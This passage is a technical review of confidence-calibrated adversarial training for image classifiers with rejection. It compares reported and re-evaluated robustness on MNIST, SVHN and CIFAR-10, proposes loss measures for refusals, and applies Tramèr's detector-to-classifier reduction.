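A similar anomaly appeared on SVHN at twice the training budget. The confidence-maximising attack alone produced a false positive rate of 42.1%, and adding the other attacks raised it to 49.5%. The black-box attacks alone reached only 4.5%, so part of the increase must have come from the usual PGD attack. Although PGD isn't designed to maximise confidence in the wrong label, it found confident mistakes that the confidence-maximising attack missed.

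### When one budget contains another

As noted above, the L2 budget of 2 on the colour datasets contains every change that the L∞ budget of 0.03 allows, so CCAT's true L2 errors there must be at least as high as its L∞ errors. The reported L2 errors are lower, so they must be too low. The false positive rate is the best measure for this comparison because its denominator doesn't depend on the attack. CCAT's reported rate was 35.5% for L∞ and 25.4% for L2 on SVHN, and 59.9% for L∞ and 43.7% for L2 on CIFAR-10. The L2 attacks therefore missed successful changes to at least 10% of all images on SVHN and 16% on CIFAR-10.

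The bounds given earlier need a small correction, because the confidence-thresholded error is divided by the number of images that can pass the threshold, and more images might pass within the larger L2 ball. Judging by their accuracy before and after rejection, both CCAT networks accepted at least about 95% of clean images. So even if every image could pass within the L2 ball, the true L2 error would be at least 95% of the L∞ error. This lowers the bounds to about 37% on SVHN and 65% on CIFAR-10, still well above the reported 29.0% and 52.2%. Stutz and colleagues don't give these bounds, which are calculated from the published errors.

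The adversarially trained networks all pass this check, with L2 errors well above their L∞ errors. The L2 attacks worked on those networks but stalled on CCAT. On SVHN, quadrupling the L2 budget of the confidence-maximising attack barely raised CCAT's error, from 19.7% at a budget of 0.5 to 21.4% at 1 and 21.9% at 2. An effective search should find many more errors with a larger budget unless the network is robust, and the L∞ results show that CCAT is not.

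MNIST allows a similar check between L0 and L1. Changing 15 pixels by at most 1 each gives an L1 length of at most 15, so any change within the L0 budget of 15 is also within the L1 budget of 18. CCAT's reported error was 14.8% for L0 but only 1.8% for L1, so its true L1 error must be at least about 14%. This time TRADES and MSD also had lower reported errors for L1 than for L0 (9.0% against 35.5% for TRADES, and 55.9% against 66.4% for MSD), so the L1 attacks on MNIST were weak in general.

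The corrected bound also shrinks CCAT's lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10. The reported L2 errors were 52.2% for CCAT and 70.9% for TRADES, but CCAT's true error is at least 65%, which cuts its lead from about 19 percentage points to at most about 6. The TRADES figure is doubtful too, because the supplement lists the same errors for L2 budgets of 1 and 2 under every attack, and doubling the budget would be unlikely to leave all of them unchanged.

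### The 2023 re-evaluation

Chen and colleagues included CCAT as a baseline for a rejection method of their own. Their attack looks for a confident wrong label by trying each wrong class separately. For an image x with correct label y, it solves one problem for every class j other than y:

$$\delta_j = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\log p_j(x+\delta)$$

The search runs as follows:

1. Pick a wrong class, a step size and a starting point, which is either the clean image or a random point within the budget.
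2. Take 200 PGD steps with momentum to raise the probability of that class, and keep the best point found.
3. Repeat this for five random starts and the clean start, and for three step sizes. These are 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 0.1, 0.01 and 0.005 on MNIST.
4. Repeat everything for the other eight wrong classes. The attack succeeds if the classifier accepts a wrong label at any step size.

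Nine classes, three step sizes and six starts make 162 runs and 32,400 steps per image. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also ran the older confidence-maximising attack on CCAT, with a step size of 0.001, 1,000 steps and ten random restarts.

They followed the published training recipe, including ρ = 10, but some details of the tests differed. The MNIST network was a LeNet, a small, early design, instead of a ResNet-20. The budgets on the colour datasets were 8/255 and 16/255, about 5% larger than 0.03 and 0.06. The lower acceptance rate of 95% on SVHN and CIFAR-10 should help CCAT against attacks. They trained each network only once, so it is unknown how much the results vary between training runs.

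The last two columns of the table show the robust accuracy with detection, in percent, that Chen and colleagues report. The first column of figures is 100% minus the error that Stutz and colleagues found with all their attacks at the same acceptance rate.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Original paper, all attacks | Retest, old attack | Retest, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, seen | 92.6 | 88.5 | 83.2 |
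| MNIST, larger | 88.1 | 85.3 | 75.5 |
| SVHN, seen | 63.5 | 64.1 | 45.3 |
| SVHN, doubled | 57.8 | 62.3 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10, seen | 34.0 | 43.7 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10, doubled | 10.7 | 38.2 | 8.8 |

The results changed most on SVHN at the doubled perturbation budget. Under the new attack, doubling the budget lowered robust accuracy from 45.3% to 9.1%, whereas under the old attack accuracy had fallen only from 64.1% to 62.3%. Confident wrong labels were common just outside the training ball, but the old attack hadn't found them, so the small drop looked like strong evidence that low confidence extended beyond the ball. Adding AutoAttack lowered accuracy further, to 5.5%, so the new attack had also missed some.

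On CIFAR-10, the drop from 38.2% to 8.8% is easy to misread because the 38.2% comes from only one of the old attacks. The original paper's full set of attacks, including the black-box ones, had already left only 10.7% at the doubled budget, so the retest confirmed a failure that was already visible in the original results.

The first column also uses a slightly different measure from the retest, which reports robust accuracy with detection and so counts rejected clean images as errors. This can lower the retest figures by at most the share of clean images rejected, which was 1.8% on MNIST, 7.7% on SVHN and 9.1% on CIFAR-10. Both CIFAR-10 differences between the original paper and the new attack are within that limit, so they may not reflect a stronger attack. The differences on SVHN (18 and 49 points) and MNIST (9 and 13 points) far exceed it, although the different network may explain part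 of the MNIST differences.

*Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), which uses CCAT as its comparison method, still describes it as generalising strongly to large perturbations and reliably rejecting perturbed inputs. For L∞ attacks, the evidence supports that description only on MNIST.

### Adversarial training with the same threshold rule

CCAT could be less robust than reported and still be better than the alternatives. Chen and colleagues added a confidence threshold to ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, set by the same rule as CCAT's, and tested all three methods against the new attack and AutoAttack. The table gives the robust accuracy with detection, in percent.

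| Training | MNIST, seen | SVHN, seen | CIFAR-10, seen | MNIST, larger | SVHN, doubled | CIFAR-10, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 91.6 | 46.1 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| TRADES | 94.0 | 52.9 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 15.1 |
| CCAT | 83.2 | 45.3 | 27.7 | 75.5 | 5.5 | 8.8 |

CCAT has the lowest robust accuracy in every column except MNIST at the larger budget, though a few of the gaps are too small to matter. On SVHN at the seen budget, CCAT and adversarial training are less than a point apart, well within the sampling error for 1,000 images. The original paper reported that CCAT led half-clean adversarial training by about 17 points there. On CIFAR-10 at the doubled budget, the difference between 8.8% and 10.5% is also too small to interpret.

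Adversarial training's results changed much less between the two papers. On SVHN at the doubled budget, the version trained only on attacked images had an error of 87.1% in the original tests at 95% acceptance, and Chen and colleagues' version had 88.2%. The original attacks were good enough to measure adversarial training but not CCAT, so the comparison favoured CCAT.

On CIFAR-10, the new comparison is instead biased against CCAT. Chen and colleagues trained the ordinary adversarial network with an improved recipe, including weight decay, which discourages large weights, and a learning rate that drops sharply near the end of training. They trained CCAT with its original recipe, without weight decay. Some of the 22-point gap at the seen budget may come from these choices. SVHN is a fairer test because both methods used similar recipes without weight decay, and CCAT's lead over adversarial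 training disappeared there too.

On MNIST, by contrast, the attacks fooled adversarial training and TRADES on every image at a budget of 0.4, while CCAT's robust accuracy was 75.5%. Because the other two are already at zero, a stronger attack would remove CCAT's advantage only if it also succeeded on the remaining three quarters of the images. The tradeoff is lower robust accuracy at the budget used in training, where CCAT is 8 points below adversarial training and 11 below TRADES.

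CCAT also remained more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, CCAT accepted 90.9% of clean test images and labelled 93.2% of those correctly. The adversarially trained classifier accepted 87.0% and labelled 90.6% of those correctly. The product of the two rates, which is the share of all clean images both accepted and labelled correctly, was 84.7% for CCAT and 78.8% for adversarial training. On SVHN, the shares were 91.4% and 87.6%.

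### Which change made the attack stronger?

The new attack differs from the old one in several ways, and Chen and colleagues tested these changes on CCAT only in combination. Their comparison doesn't show which difference mattered, but some explanations are more plausible than others.

The logarithm in the new objective probably isn't the reason. The gradient of log p_j is the gradient of p_j divided by p_j:

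$$\nabla \log p_j(x+\delta) = \frac{1}{p_j(x+\delta)}\;\nabla p_j(x+\delta)$$

Since p_j is positive, every component of the gradient keeps its sign. The original attack uses only these signs, so each step moves the pixels in the same direction whether the attack maximises the probability or its logarithm. The logarithm also ranks the points of a run in the same order, so the attack would keep the same best point. Using the logarithm could help only in extreme cases, such as when a probability is so small that the computer rounds its gradient to zero.

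Running the attack separately for each wrong class is a stronger candidate. The original attack always raises the probability of whichever wrong class is currently most probable. In the flat part of a CCAT network's ε-ball, tiny differences determine which class that is. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.102 there and "ship" has 0.101. The original attack would push toward "dog" and might get stuck at 0.15, even if a path toward "ship" led to a confidence of 0.9. A run targeting "ship" would follow that path from the start.

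Stutz and colleagues knew of this alternative, which Goodfellow and others had used in an earlier attack. Skipping the extra runs to save computation makes sense during training, but much less so in a final test.

Larger steps may also have helped. The old attack started with a step size of 0.001, and its backtracking divided that by 1.1 after every failed move and never increased it. After 50 failures, the steps were about 117 times smaller. The search could therefore nearly stop in a flat region, where many moves bring no immediate improvement. The new attack also tried steps five and ten times the old starting size, which can carry it across such a region.

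The SVHN anomaly described above is weak evidence for the same conclusion. At the doubled budget of 0.06, the usual PGD attack found confident mistakes that the specialised attack had missed. Its initial step size was 0.05, which was nearly the whole budget and 50 times the specialised attack's step size. However, the two attacks also had different objectives and numbers of restarts, so the step size may not explain the result.

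Dropping backtracking is unlikely to explain the improvement by itself. Chen and colleagues describe PGD with momentum and don't mention backtracking for the new attack, but in the original tests on SVHN, removing backtracking made the attack fail completely. If the new attack didn't use backtracking, some other change must have more than compensated for its absence.

The new attack also used more computation. Its 32,400 steps take about 65,000 forward and backward passes per image, compared with about 30,000 for the old attack's 10,000 steps, which each need an extra forward pass for backtracking. Running the old attack for longer would probably not have matched the new result, since doubling the length of a single run had raised the error on SVHN by only half a point. More random starts might have achieved part of it, given how much the original ten had added.

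Two more experiments would help to distinguish between the main possible explanations. One would run the attack separately for each wrong class with only the smallest step size, and the other would use all three step sizes without separate runs for each class. The results would matter to anyone who wants to improve CCAT's training attack, because adding larger steps there would take almost no extra computation, whereas attacking nine classes separately would multiply the computation needed for training by about nine.

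### What the retest did not cover

Chen and colleagues used only L∞ attacks. They did not retest the L2, L1 and L0 results, the adversarial frames or the noise images, and these include most of the evidence that CCAT generalises to unfamiliar kinds of attack.

Their results still put an upper bound on CCAT's robustness in L2. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, which is within the L2 budget of 2. At that budget, their CCAT networks therefore have a robust accuracy with detection of at most 45.3% on SVHN and 27.7% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training had L2 errors above 98% on both datasets in the original paper, so CCAT may well still be ahead in L2. We don't know by how much, because an attack designed for L2 could lower CCAT's accuracy much further than one designed for L∞.

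The same reasoning doesn't work for L1 and L0 on the colour datasets. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 0.03 gives an L1 length of about 92, nearly four times the budget of 24, and changes far more pixels than the L0 budget allows. The only evidence is from the original attacks. Stutz and colleagues report that the step size was much harder to tune for L1 and L0, and that the L0 version of PGD seemed to get stuck easily. CCAT's L0 error of 3.5% on SVHN could therefore rise considerably under a better search, as its L∞ error did.

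The results on frames and noise images have a similar weakness, because Stutz and colleagues used the confidence-maximising PGD attack for both. CCAT's error of 3.7% on SVHN frames, and its rejection of every optimised noise image, show that this search failed. Running the attack separately for each class and with a wider range of step sizes would directly test whether confident mistakes exist there too. The results on ordinary image corruptions don't have this problem, because those images come from a fixed dataset and involve no search.

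## What does it cost to refuse inputs that were changed only slightly?

The error measures used so far don't penalise refusing a perturbed image, however small the change. Chen and colleagues object that refusals have downsides in many applications, and that methods that ignore them may refuse far too often. Their main example is CCAT on MNIST at a budget of 0.4, where it had done best against their attacks. For 99.3% of the test images, they could make the network refuse without changing any pixel value by more than 0.02.

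### Refusal as an attacker's goal

An attacker who can't make a classifier accept a wrong label may still benefit from making it refuse the input. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose classifier refuses a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may be unable to determine how to react, and a person may have to take over and adjust the speed.

A hospital might send refused scans to a doctor. This adds little work if refusals are rare, but an attacker who can alter every scan could send all of them to the doctors, and the classifier would no longer save any work. On MNIST, CCAT refused 1.8% of clean digits. At that rate, people in an office that reads 10,000 digits a day would have to check about 180 of them. If an attacker could alter every digit by up to 0.02, they might have to check about 9,930.

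The attack that causes refusals is PGD with the goal reversed: it looks for the point where the network's confidence is lowest. The logarithm of the confidence is the largest logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. The class with the largest logit can change abruptly during the search, so Chen and colleagues replace the largest logit with a smooth approximation:

$$\max_k z_k \approx \frac{1}{100}\,\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{100\,z_k}$$

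If two logits are tied at 2, for example, the approximation gives 2.007. It accounts for both tied classes, which helps because confidence is lowest at a tie.

This attack uses the same starting points and step sizes as the search for confident wrong labels, but it takes only a ninth as many steps (3,600 per image) because it doesn't need a separate run for each wrong class.

### Putting a price on refusals

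To account for these costs, Chen and colleagues introduce a rejection loss ℓ(r), the cost of refusing an image that the attacker has changed by r. It lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is the cost of an accepted wrong label, and it never increases as r grows. Their reasoning is that a classifier should be able to label a barely changed image, while a heavily changed one may have no good answer. They use two forms:

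$$\ell_{\text{step}}(r) = [\,r \le \alpha_0\,\epsilon\,] \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(r) = \left(1-\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^{t}$$

The step loss gives the full penalty for refusing an input changed by up to a share α₀ of the budget, and no penalty beyond that. With the ramp loss, the penalty falls gradually as the change grows, and faster for larger t. For a change of half the budget, the penalty is 0.5 with t = 1, 0.25 with t = 2 and about 0.06 with t = 4.

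The total robust loss assumes that the attacker picks the most costly outcome for each image. With g(x) again standing for the output of the whole system and ⊥ for a refusal, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\max\Big(\,[\,g(x_n+\delta)\notin\{y_n,\bot\}\,],\;\;[\,g(x_n+\delta)=\bot\,]\;\ell(\|\delta\|)\Big)$$

The right rejection loss depends on the application, and the designer may not know it in advance. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a whole curve, the robust error curve, from which anyone can calculate the total loss for their own ℓ:

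$$s(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha\epsilon}[\,g(x_n+\delta)\neq y_n\,],\;\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}[\,g(x_n+\delta)\notin\{y_n,\bot\}\,]\Big)$$

An image counts as an error at α if the attacker can cause a refusal using at most a share α of the budget, or can get a wrong label accepted using any amount up to the whole budget. At α = 0, only refusals of clean images count, so the curve starts at robust error with detection. At α = 1, every refusal counts, and the curve ends at ordinary robust error. The total loss for a step is the height of the curve at α₀. For a ramp it is a weighted average of the curve, with more weight on small changes:

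$$t\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha$$

Suppose 320 of 1,000 images are errors at α = 0. The attacker can get another 400 refused, but only by using at least 30% of the budget, and cannot affect the remaining 280. A step loss with α₀ = 0.05 gives a total of 0.32, because none of the 400 refusals happens within 5% of the budget. With α₀ = 0.5, the total is 0.72. A ramp loss with t = 2 assigns (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 to each of the 400 refusals, so the total is 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.516.

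### How CCAT scores when refusals count

The table gives the total robust loss at the budgets used in training, for CCAT and for adversarial training with the same threshold rule. The middle columns use the step loss with different values of α₀.

| Dataset and training | α₀ = 0 | α₀ = 0.01 | α₀ = 0.05 | α₀ = 0.1 | Ramp, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.097 |
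| MNIST, CCAT | 0.168 | 0.172 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.539 | 0.542 |
| SVHN, CCAT | 0.547 | 0.629 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 0.723 | 0.729 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 |

On SVHN, CCAT and adversarial training have almost the same loss when refusing a perturbed image adds nothing to it. When refusing an image changed by at most 5% of the perturbation budget counts toward the loss, CCAT's loss rises to the maximum of 1.000, while adversarial training's doesn't change. All of CCAT's robust accuracy on SVHN and CIFAR-10 therefore came from images that an attacker could get refused with a change that small. The budget on these datasets was 8/255, so 5% of it is 0.0016, or 0.4 of a grey level (the smallest step in an 8-bit image).

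Each refusal that the attack finds is real, and a loss of 1.000 can't go any higher. These results therefore don't have the weakness of CCAT's reported robustness, where better searches kept finding more errors. A stronger attack could still raise the losses for adversarial training.

The attack changes pixel values by fractions of a grey level, which an ordinary 8-bit image file can't store. An attacker who has to supply such a file must change at least one pixel value by a whole grey level, which is 13% of CCAT's original training budget of 0.03. That is larger than the 5% or 10% in the table, so it should make refusals easier to cause, although these experiments didn't restrict the attack to whole grey levels.

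### Why the training target leads to this

CCAT's sensitivity to small changes follows from what it trains the network to do. Stutz and colleagues report a threshold of about 0.6 on SVHN, and their target formula shows how far an image can move before the target confidence falls below it. With K classes, the target for the correct class is λ + (1 − λ)/K. Setting this equal to τ and solving for the size of the change r gives

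$$\frac{r}{\epsilon} = 1-\left(\frac{K\tau-1}{K-1}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

With ten classes and τ = 0.6, the fraction in brackets is 5/9, or 0.556. With ρ = 10, its tenth root is 0.943, so the target confidence falls to the threshold when the perturbation reaches 5.7% of the budget. For a budget of 0.03, this is a change of about 0.0017, less than half a grey level. A network that matched its targets exactly would therefore refuse every training image that the attack had changed by one grey level or more.

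The target confidence falls below a higher threshold at a smaller perturbation. Chen and colleagues used a lower acceptance rate on SVHN, so their threshold should be higher than 0.6 for a similar network. If the threshold were 0.8, for example, the target confidence would fall below it at 2.5% of the perturbation budget.

On MNIST the budget is ten times as large, so the same calculation with τ = 0.6 allows a change of 0.017, or about four grey levels. This is close to what Chen and colleagues measured. At the training budget of 0.3, allowing refusals within 1% of the budget (a change of 0.003) hardly affected CCAT's loss, while allowing them within 5% (0.015) raised the loss to 0.926. The target confidence falls from 0.91 to 0.64 between those two points.

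The calculation describes the training targets, which a trained network may not match on new images or for every kind of change. But the measurements agree with it well enough that the refusals seem to result from the design rather than from poor training.

### Refusals that the attacker didn't seek

Fentham, Parker and Ryan reached a similar conclusion in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, using attacks that weren't designed to cause refusals. They compared CCAT with their own method, the Reed-Muller Aggregation Network (RMAggNet), which uses 16 networks on MNIST. Each network predicts whether the image belongs to a certain set of about half the classes. The 16 predictions form a string of ones and zeros, and each class has its own codeword of the same length. The codewords are different enough that the method can correct up to three wrong predictions.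 If the string differs from every codeword in more than three places, the method refuses to classify the image.

In one test, each method received the same adversarial images, which were made by attacking a separate network. The table gives the MNIST results in percent, with RMAggNet correcting up to three answers.

| L∞ budget | CCAT without a threshold, correct | CCAT with τ = 0.3, refused | RMAggNet, correct | RMAggNet, refused | RMAggNet, wrong |
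|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.10 | 73.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.30 | 10.4 | 100.0 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 87.1 |

At a budget of 0.05, CCAT's most probable class was correct for 91.2% of the images, but with a threshold of 0.3 it refused every image. That threshold is low, and with it CCAT refused only 0.1% of clean digits. When Fentham and colleagues attacked the CCAT network directly at the same budget, its most probable class was still correct for 44.8% of the images, and it again refused every image.

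The researchers tested CCAT with standard attacks from a software library and didn't adapt them to its confidence threshold, so the absence of accepted wrong labels is weak evidence of robustness. The refusals are stronger evidence that small changes can make CCAT refuse an input, because an attacker who was trying to cause refusals could cause at least as many.

In the CIFAR-10 test with transferred L2 changes of up to 0.30, CCAT accepted 61.4% of the images at a threshold of 0.3 and labelled 49.7% of all the images correctly. If the attack used its whole L2 budget, at least one pixel value in each image must have changed by 0.0054 or more, which is 18% of CCAT's usual training budget. The target confidence for a change of 0.0054 is about 0.22, well below the threshold. So if this network had the usual training budget, it was less sensitive to transferred changes than it was trained to be.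 It was also a different network from the original, and its clean accuracy was only 76.4%.

CCAT can also refuse inputs when there is no attacker. In the original tests, it rejected nearly every noisy photograph, so a cheap camera or poor light might cause some of the same disruption as an attack.

### When refusal is the better failure

A refusal is often less harmful than a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues themselves write that abstaining is often much safer for a self-driving car than making an incorrect decision. If the car can fall back on a map or another sensor, refusing to classify a sign may do almost no harm. An operator may also notice a sudden increase in refusals and investigate, whereas a confident wrong label may go unnoticed. Fentham and colleagues recommend CCAT for applications that can't tolerate any uncertainty about a result, but consider it a poor fit where someone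 still has to process the refused inputs by hand or with a more expensive system.

The step loss doesn't capture this difference, because it penalizes refusing a slightly changed image as much as accepting a wrong label. Suppose instead that such a refusal has a penalty of c, between 0 and 1, while the other errors keep their full penalty. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, counting refusals within 5% of the budget, CCAT's total loss would be 0.245 + 0.749c. Adversarial training has a loss of 1.000 there whatever the value of c, since the attacker can get a wrong label accepted for every image. CCAT's loss is lower for every value of c, and much lower when c is small. At c = 0.1, it would be 0.32.

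This argument doesn't help CCAT in the other settings, where it had no advantage even when refusals added nothing to the loss. On CIFAR-10 at the training budget, its loss would be 0.723 + 0.277c, compared with about 0.50 for adversarial training. On SVHN it would be 0.547 + 0.453c, compared with 0.539, so the two methods are practically tied at c = 0 and CCAT falls further behind as c increases. Preferring refusals to wrong labels is a reason to use CCAT only if it prevents more wrong labels than adversarial training, and against these attacks it did so only on MNIST at the larger budget.

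### What a smaller ρ would trade

Lowering ρ is the most direct way to make CCAT tolerate small changes, because the target then falls more slowly. The table shows where the target would cross a threshold of 0.6 with ten classes and a budget of 0.03. In practice the threshold would change too, because the designer sets it separately for each network.

| ρ | Share of budget at the crossing | Size of change | Grey levels |
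|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4% | 0.0133 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 25.5% | 0.0076 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 13.7% | 0.0041 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 9.3% | 0.0028 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.0017 | 0.4 |

Even ρ = 4 would allow a change of only about one grey level. Tolerating larger changes would make the training more like ordinary adversarial training.

Stutz and colleagues found that lowering ρ from 10 to 4 made no clear difference to the error with rejection at the training budget and hardly changed errors on clean images. The main drawback they report is weaker protection against attacks not used in training. But they compared these values using the older attack, which missed many confident wrong labels, so a stronger attack might change the ranking.

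It is also unclear how much tolerance a smaller ρ would add. With ρ = 1 on CIFAR-10, the training target gives the correct class the highest probability up to the edge of the perturbation ball, yet the network's error under attack was 95.3% without rejection. The network evidently had not learned to keep the correct label over the whole ball, and it may not have learned to do so over the inner part either.

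Another option would be to keep λ at 1 for all changes up to a chosen size, such as two grey levels, and let it fall only after that. CCAT's current target falls fastest right next to the clean image, so this flat region would be closer to the trusted neighbourhood that Wu and colleagues suggested. It would make part of the training equivalent to ordinary adversarial training with a small perturbation limit, which would probably lower clean accuracy somewhat, though less than training at the full limit does. Measuring the robust error curve for networks with a flat region, and for networks with smaller values of ρ, would show how much tolerance each adjustment adds and how many more wrong labels get through.

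## Is rejecting attacked inputs easier than classifying them?

It seems easier to notice that something is wrong with an image than to work out what it originally showed, and CCAT relies on this difference. Tramèr proved that the difference is limited. If a classifier with a reject option is robust at distance ε, one can build a classifier that always answers and is equally robust at ε/2. The new classifier would take an impractical amount of computing time, but the proof still helps check whether a reported robustness is believable. One of CCAT's results looks very doubtful by this check.

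Tramèr uses "detector" to mean a classifier with a reject option and scores it by robust error with detection, which counts rejected clean images as errors.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector g has a robust error with detection of β at distance ε. The new classifier handles any input x̂, attacked or not, as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g accepts it, output g's label.
2. If g rejects it, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and output that input's label.
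3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

By the theorem, this classifier's ordinary robust error at ε/2 is at most β. To prove this, let x be a clean image with label y on which g is robust, meaning that g labels x correctly and, for each input within ε of x, either rejects it or labels it y. Suppose an attacker moves x to some x̂ at most ε/2 away.

If g accepts x̂, its label is y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If g rejects x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x. The search may find a different input x′ instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that input can be:

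$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

So g labels x′ as y too. The new classifier is therefore correct everywhere within ε/2 of x, and it can fail only on images where g fails at ε. It is also at least as accurate as g on clean images, because it copies every label g gives.

For example, if the budget is 8 grey levels, the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4 and the search can change it by up to 4 more, so the result stays within 8 of the original. If the attacker could change it by 5, the search might end up 9 away, where g may accept a wrong label.

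Tramèr compares rejecting attacked inputs to detecting errors in a transmitted message, and classifying them to correcting those errors. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. Flipping two bits can't turn one message into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearer message.

### From a classifier to a detector

The converse builds a detector from an ordinary classifier f with robust error β at distance ε/2. The detector runs f on the input x̂ and searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that f labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it outputs f's label. The detector's robust error with detection at distance ε is at most β.

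Let x be an image with correct label y on which f is robust at ε/2. The detector accepts x and labels it correctly, because f gives the label y everywhere within ε/2 of x. Suppose an attacker moves x to a point x̂ up to ε away and the detector accepts x̂. Then f gives a single label to everything within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so f labels it y and must also label x̂ y. The attacker therefore can't get a wrong label accepted.

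Tramèr states this result for any measure of distance, but the proof requires a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, but not always under L0. If the L0 budget is one pixel, half the budget allows no change, so every accurate classifier is robust to changes of that size. But if two images of different classes differ in only one pixel, no detector can be robust on both at the full budget.

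The converse construction also lowers clean accuracy, because its detector rejects every clean image within ε/2 of a point that f labels differently. If f labels 90% of clean images correctly but is robust on only 60%, the detector accepts and correctly labels only 60%. Chen and colleagues based their rejection method on this construction, using PGD to search for nearby points where the label changes.

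### What "inefficient" means

These constructions are impractical because they search over all nearby inputs. With a search distance of 4 grey levels, each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image has about nine options, which gives roughly 10^2931 images to check. A gradient search would be much faster, but it might miss an accepted input, and the classifier's output would then be a guess.

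People easily recognise slightly altered images, so the existence of a robust classifier would not be surprising. Tramèr's argument depends on the construction being explicit and needing no extra training data. The construction uses the trained detector unchanged and spends all the additional computing time on classifying new inputs. If a detector's reported robustness implies a far better classifier than anyone has built, then someone has found a way to turn computing time into robustness. Tramèr knows of no way to do this.

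The evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by data than by computing time. Tramèr cites a proof that, for one artificial task, more robust classifiers need more data however much computing time is available. Adversarial training can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so its failures are on new images. Tramèr acknowledges that the question is still open. Extra computing time makes robust classification possible for some contrived problems, but Tramèr doubts that natural images are like this.

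The reduction also extends some known limits from classifiers to detectors. If no classifier, however slow, can combine a certain clean accuracy with a certain robustness at ε, then no detector can combine them at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the distance for detectors as ε/2, which doesn't follow from the theorem and appears to be a slip.)

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, comparing the robust accuracy each one implied at half the distance with that of the best available classifier. For 12 of them, the implied accuracy was higher. These 12 include the LID and Mahalanobis detectors that Stutz and colleagues tested and the detector from *GAT*.

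| Detector | Dataset | Distance | Reported robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| *GAT* | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

Some of the 12 detectors' results are much less plausible than others. One detector's reported figure was 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier, which is hardly suspicious. For seven detectors, the gap was over 20 points on at least one dataset. The largest gap was 74 points, for an MNIST detector tested with an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

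Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and researchers later broke several of them. For example, the Mahalanobis detector's reported results implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% for perturbations of size 20/255 (about 0.08), but Stutz and colleagues measured an error of 94.1% at the smaller size of 0.03.

Defenses with mathematical guarantees give a cleaner comparison, because their robustness doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A guaranteed detector had 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The detector therefore tolerated twice the distance at about the same accuracy, as the two theorems suggest. Tramèr cautions that the test is less meaningful here, since unlimited computing time clearly helps prove that a classifier is robust.

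### CCAT's results under the same test

CCAT is not one of the 14 detectors, and Tramèr's paper doesn't cite it. The published errors are enough to apply the test, but they leave out some rejected clean images that Tramèr's measure counts. The implied accuracies in the table are therefore too high by at most the share of clean images rejected, which is about one percentage point on MNIST, two on SVHN and up to five on CIFAR-10.

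The comparison figures come from Tramèr, from Stutz and colleagues' adversarially trained SVHN network without rejection, and from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which compared its new attack with several older ones.

| CCAT result | Implied classifier | Published classifier at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L∞ 0.06, error 53.1% | 46.9% at 0.03 | 43.1% |
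| MNIST, L∞ 0.4, error 11.9% | 88.1% at 0.2 | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.03, error 68.4% | 31.6% at 0.015 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2, error 52.2% | 47.8% at 1 | 21% for a 2019 network, 36% to 66% for a 2021 one |
| MNIST, L2 3, error 0.3% | 99.7% at 1.5 | 83.4% |

The SVHN result passes the test because, after the adjustment, the implied classifier is only about two points better than ordinary adversarial training, a difference within the sampling error. Yet Chen and colleagues' combined attacks later reduced CCAT's robust accuracy at the doubled budget to 5.5%. The test can only detect results that are too good compared with existing classifiers, so passing it is weak evidence that a result is right.

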